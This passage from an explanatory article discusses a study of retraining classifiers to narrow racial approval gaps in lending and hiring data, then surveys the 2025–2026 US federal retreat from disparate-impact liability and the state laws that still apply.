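The largest and smallest gaps were often about 20 per cent apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 per cent. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could reduce accuracy by about 5 per cent.

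A short search captured most of the benefit. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a per cent on average, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. The search usually ran for tens of models longer than necessary before the stopping rule ended it, and for longer still with logistic regression and on the mortgage data. The extra training hardly matters, because the team estimated that each model cost about $0.00004 to train, or 20 cents for 5,000.

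Retraining the same learner has limited benefits, though. For logistic regression on Adult, even a gap two standard deviations below the average would be nearly 8 points. Part of the variation also comes from differences between the 45 samples combined in the figures, and a company with only one dataset couldn't choose among samples.

On the mortgage data, changing the learner reduced the gap far more than retraining could. Boosted trees had an average gap about 11 points smaller than logistic regression's and were more accurate (78.0 per cent compared with 73.4). A lender that stopped after retraining its logistic regression a thousand times could have a certificate that further retraining was pointless and still miss a much better type of model.

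Hays and colleagues recognise this limit and present the rule as part of a wider search that could also consider other features or data. The rule also assumes that the training procedure stays the same, so it does not cover a search in which each result guides the next attempt. Their samples were small, while real lenders may have hundreds of thousands or millions of records. With that much data, retrained models would probably be more alike and more expensive to train.

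The guarantee also has a weakness when the gap comes from a test set. The model with the smallest measured gap is probably better than average, but it is also likely to be lucky. The rule assumes that luck plays at least as large a part in each new best result as in the previous one. In the experiments, the limits should have failed in at most 5 per cent of searches. On Adult, they failed in 0.6 per cent for logistic regression and boosted trees and 7.7 per cent for random forests. On the Alabama data, they failed in 16 to 38 per cent, depending on the learner. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to the artificial way they set up the test and expect the assumption to hold in practice. They may be right, but a company that offered such a certificate to a court should expect questions about it.

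Label bias is a deeper problem. The label in the mortgage data is whether the lender made the loan, so an accurate model matches past lenders' decisions. But a company's legitimate purpose is more likely to be lending to people who will repay. A search that required high accuracy could therefore discard a model that served that purpose better.

### The federal retreat since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate impact claims. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directs agencies to give such cases low priority and to review existing investigations, lawsuits and settlements.

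Trump argues that the disparate impact doctrine presumes unlawful discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, which pushes employers to balance their workforce by race and stops them from hiring on merit. He overstates the presumption, since an employer can defend a practice that serves a legitimate purpose. His concern about incentives is stronger, because defending a case is expensive and an employer might prefer to avoid a disparity even when it could justify one.

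The Department of Justice gave similar reasons for its Title VI rule and also cited the cost of investigating possible disparities. The Department of Transportation has since removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer credit, made the change for lenders. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

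The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of the Act. In its 2015 housing decision, the Supreme Court said that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as people's motives, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the CFPB finds no reference to consequences in its text. The agency also worries that disparate-impact liability would lead lenders to consider race when designing policies, or to avoid useful innovations, to reduce their legal risk.

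Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Many opponents argued that the Act's wording covers effects and that regulators had read it that way for about 50 years. They also consider disparate impact an important way to find discrimination by complex AI systems, where evidence of intent may be hard to obtain. Their case is particularly good on the history, because a Senate report on the 1976 version of the Act said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices and named Griggs as a guide. The CFPB accepts that the report supports their reading but gives the Act's text more weight.

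A lender that compares alternative models and chooses the one with the smallest racial gap has considered race in designing its policy, which the CFPB wants to avoid. But the chosen model can still apply the same rule to every applicant without using race, and it may approve more of the creditworthy applicants. Some commenters therefore asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may still use statistical techniques to check their own compliance.

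Two non-profit groups and two fair-lending consultancies sued the CFPB over the rule in May 2026. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they allege that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the agency's authority. They did not ask the court to suspend it while the case proceeds, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue into January 2027.

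### What still applies in late 2026

Neither an executive order nor an agency rule can repeal a law that Congress passed. The position now differs by area:

| Area | Main federal law | Disparate impact in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII | Still in the statute, but a low priority for federal agencies |
| Housing, including mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Still available under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision |
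| Other consumer credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Excluded by the CFPB's rule, which a court is reviewing |
| Bodies that receive federal money | Title VI | Removed from the Justice Department's regulations |

Mortgage lenders therefore still face disparate impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) expects the credit rule to matter most for products outside housing law, such as credit cards, personal loans and many car loans. Borrowers could still try disparate impact claims over those products, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law allows such claims, and courts do not have to accept the CFPB's reading.

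The four-fifths guideline may also lose official support. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Rescinding the guideline would not change Title VII. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that it can make binding rules under that law only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The agency has also voted 2–1 to propose ending a requirement that employers report workforce data, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Without those reports, outsiders would find it harder to notice a disparity.

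State law can still support claims that federal agencies no longer pursue. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules for lenders. New York City requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools, and the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios. These protections may also face challenges, because Trump's order told the Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law or the Constitution might override state disparate-impact rules.
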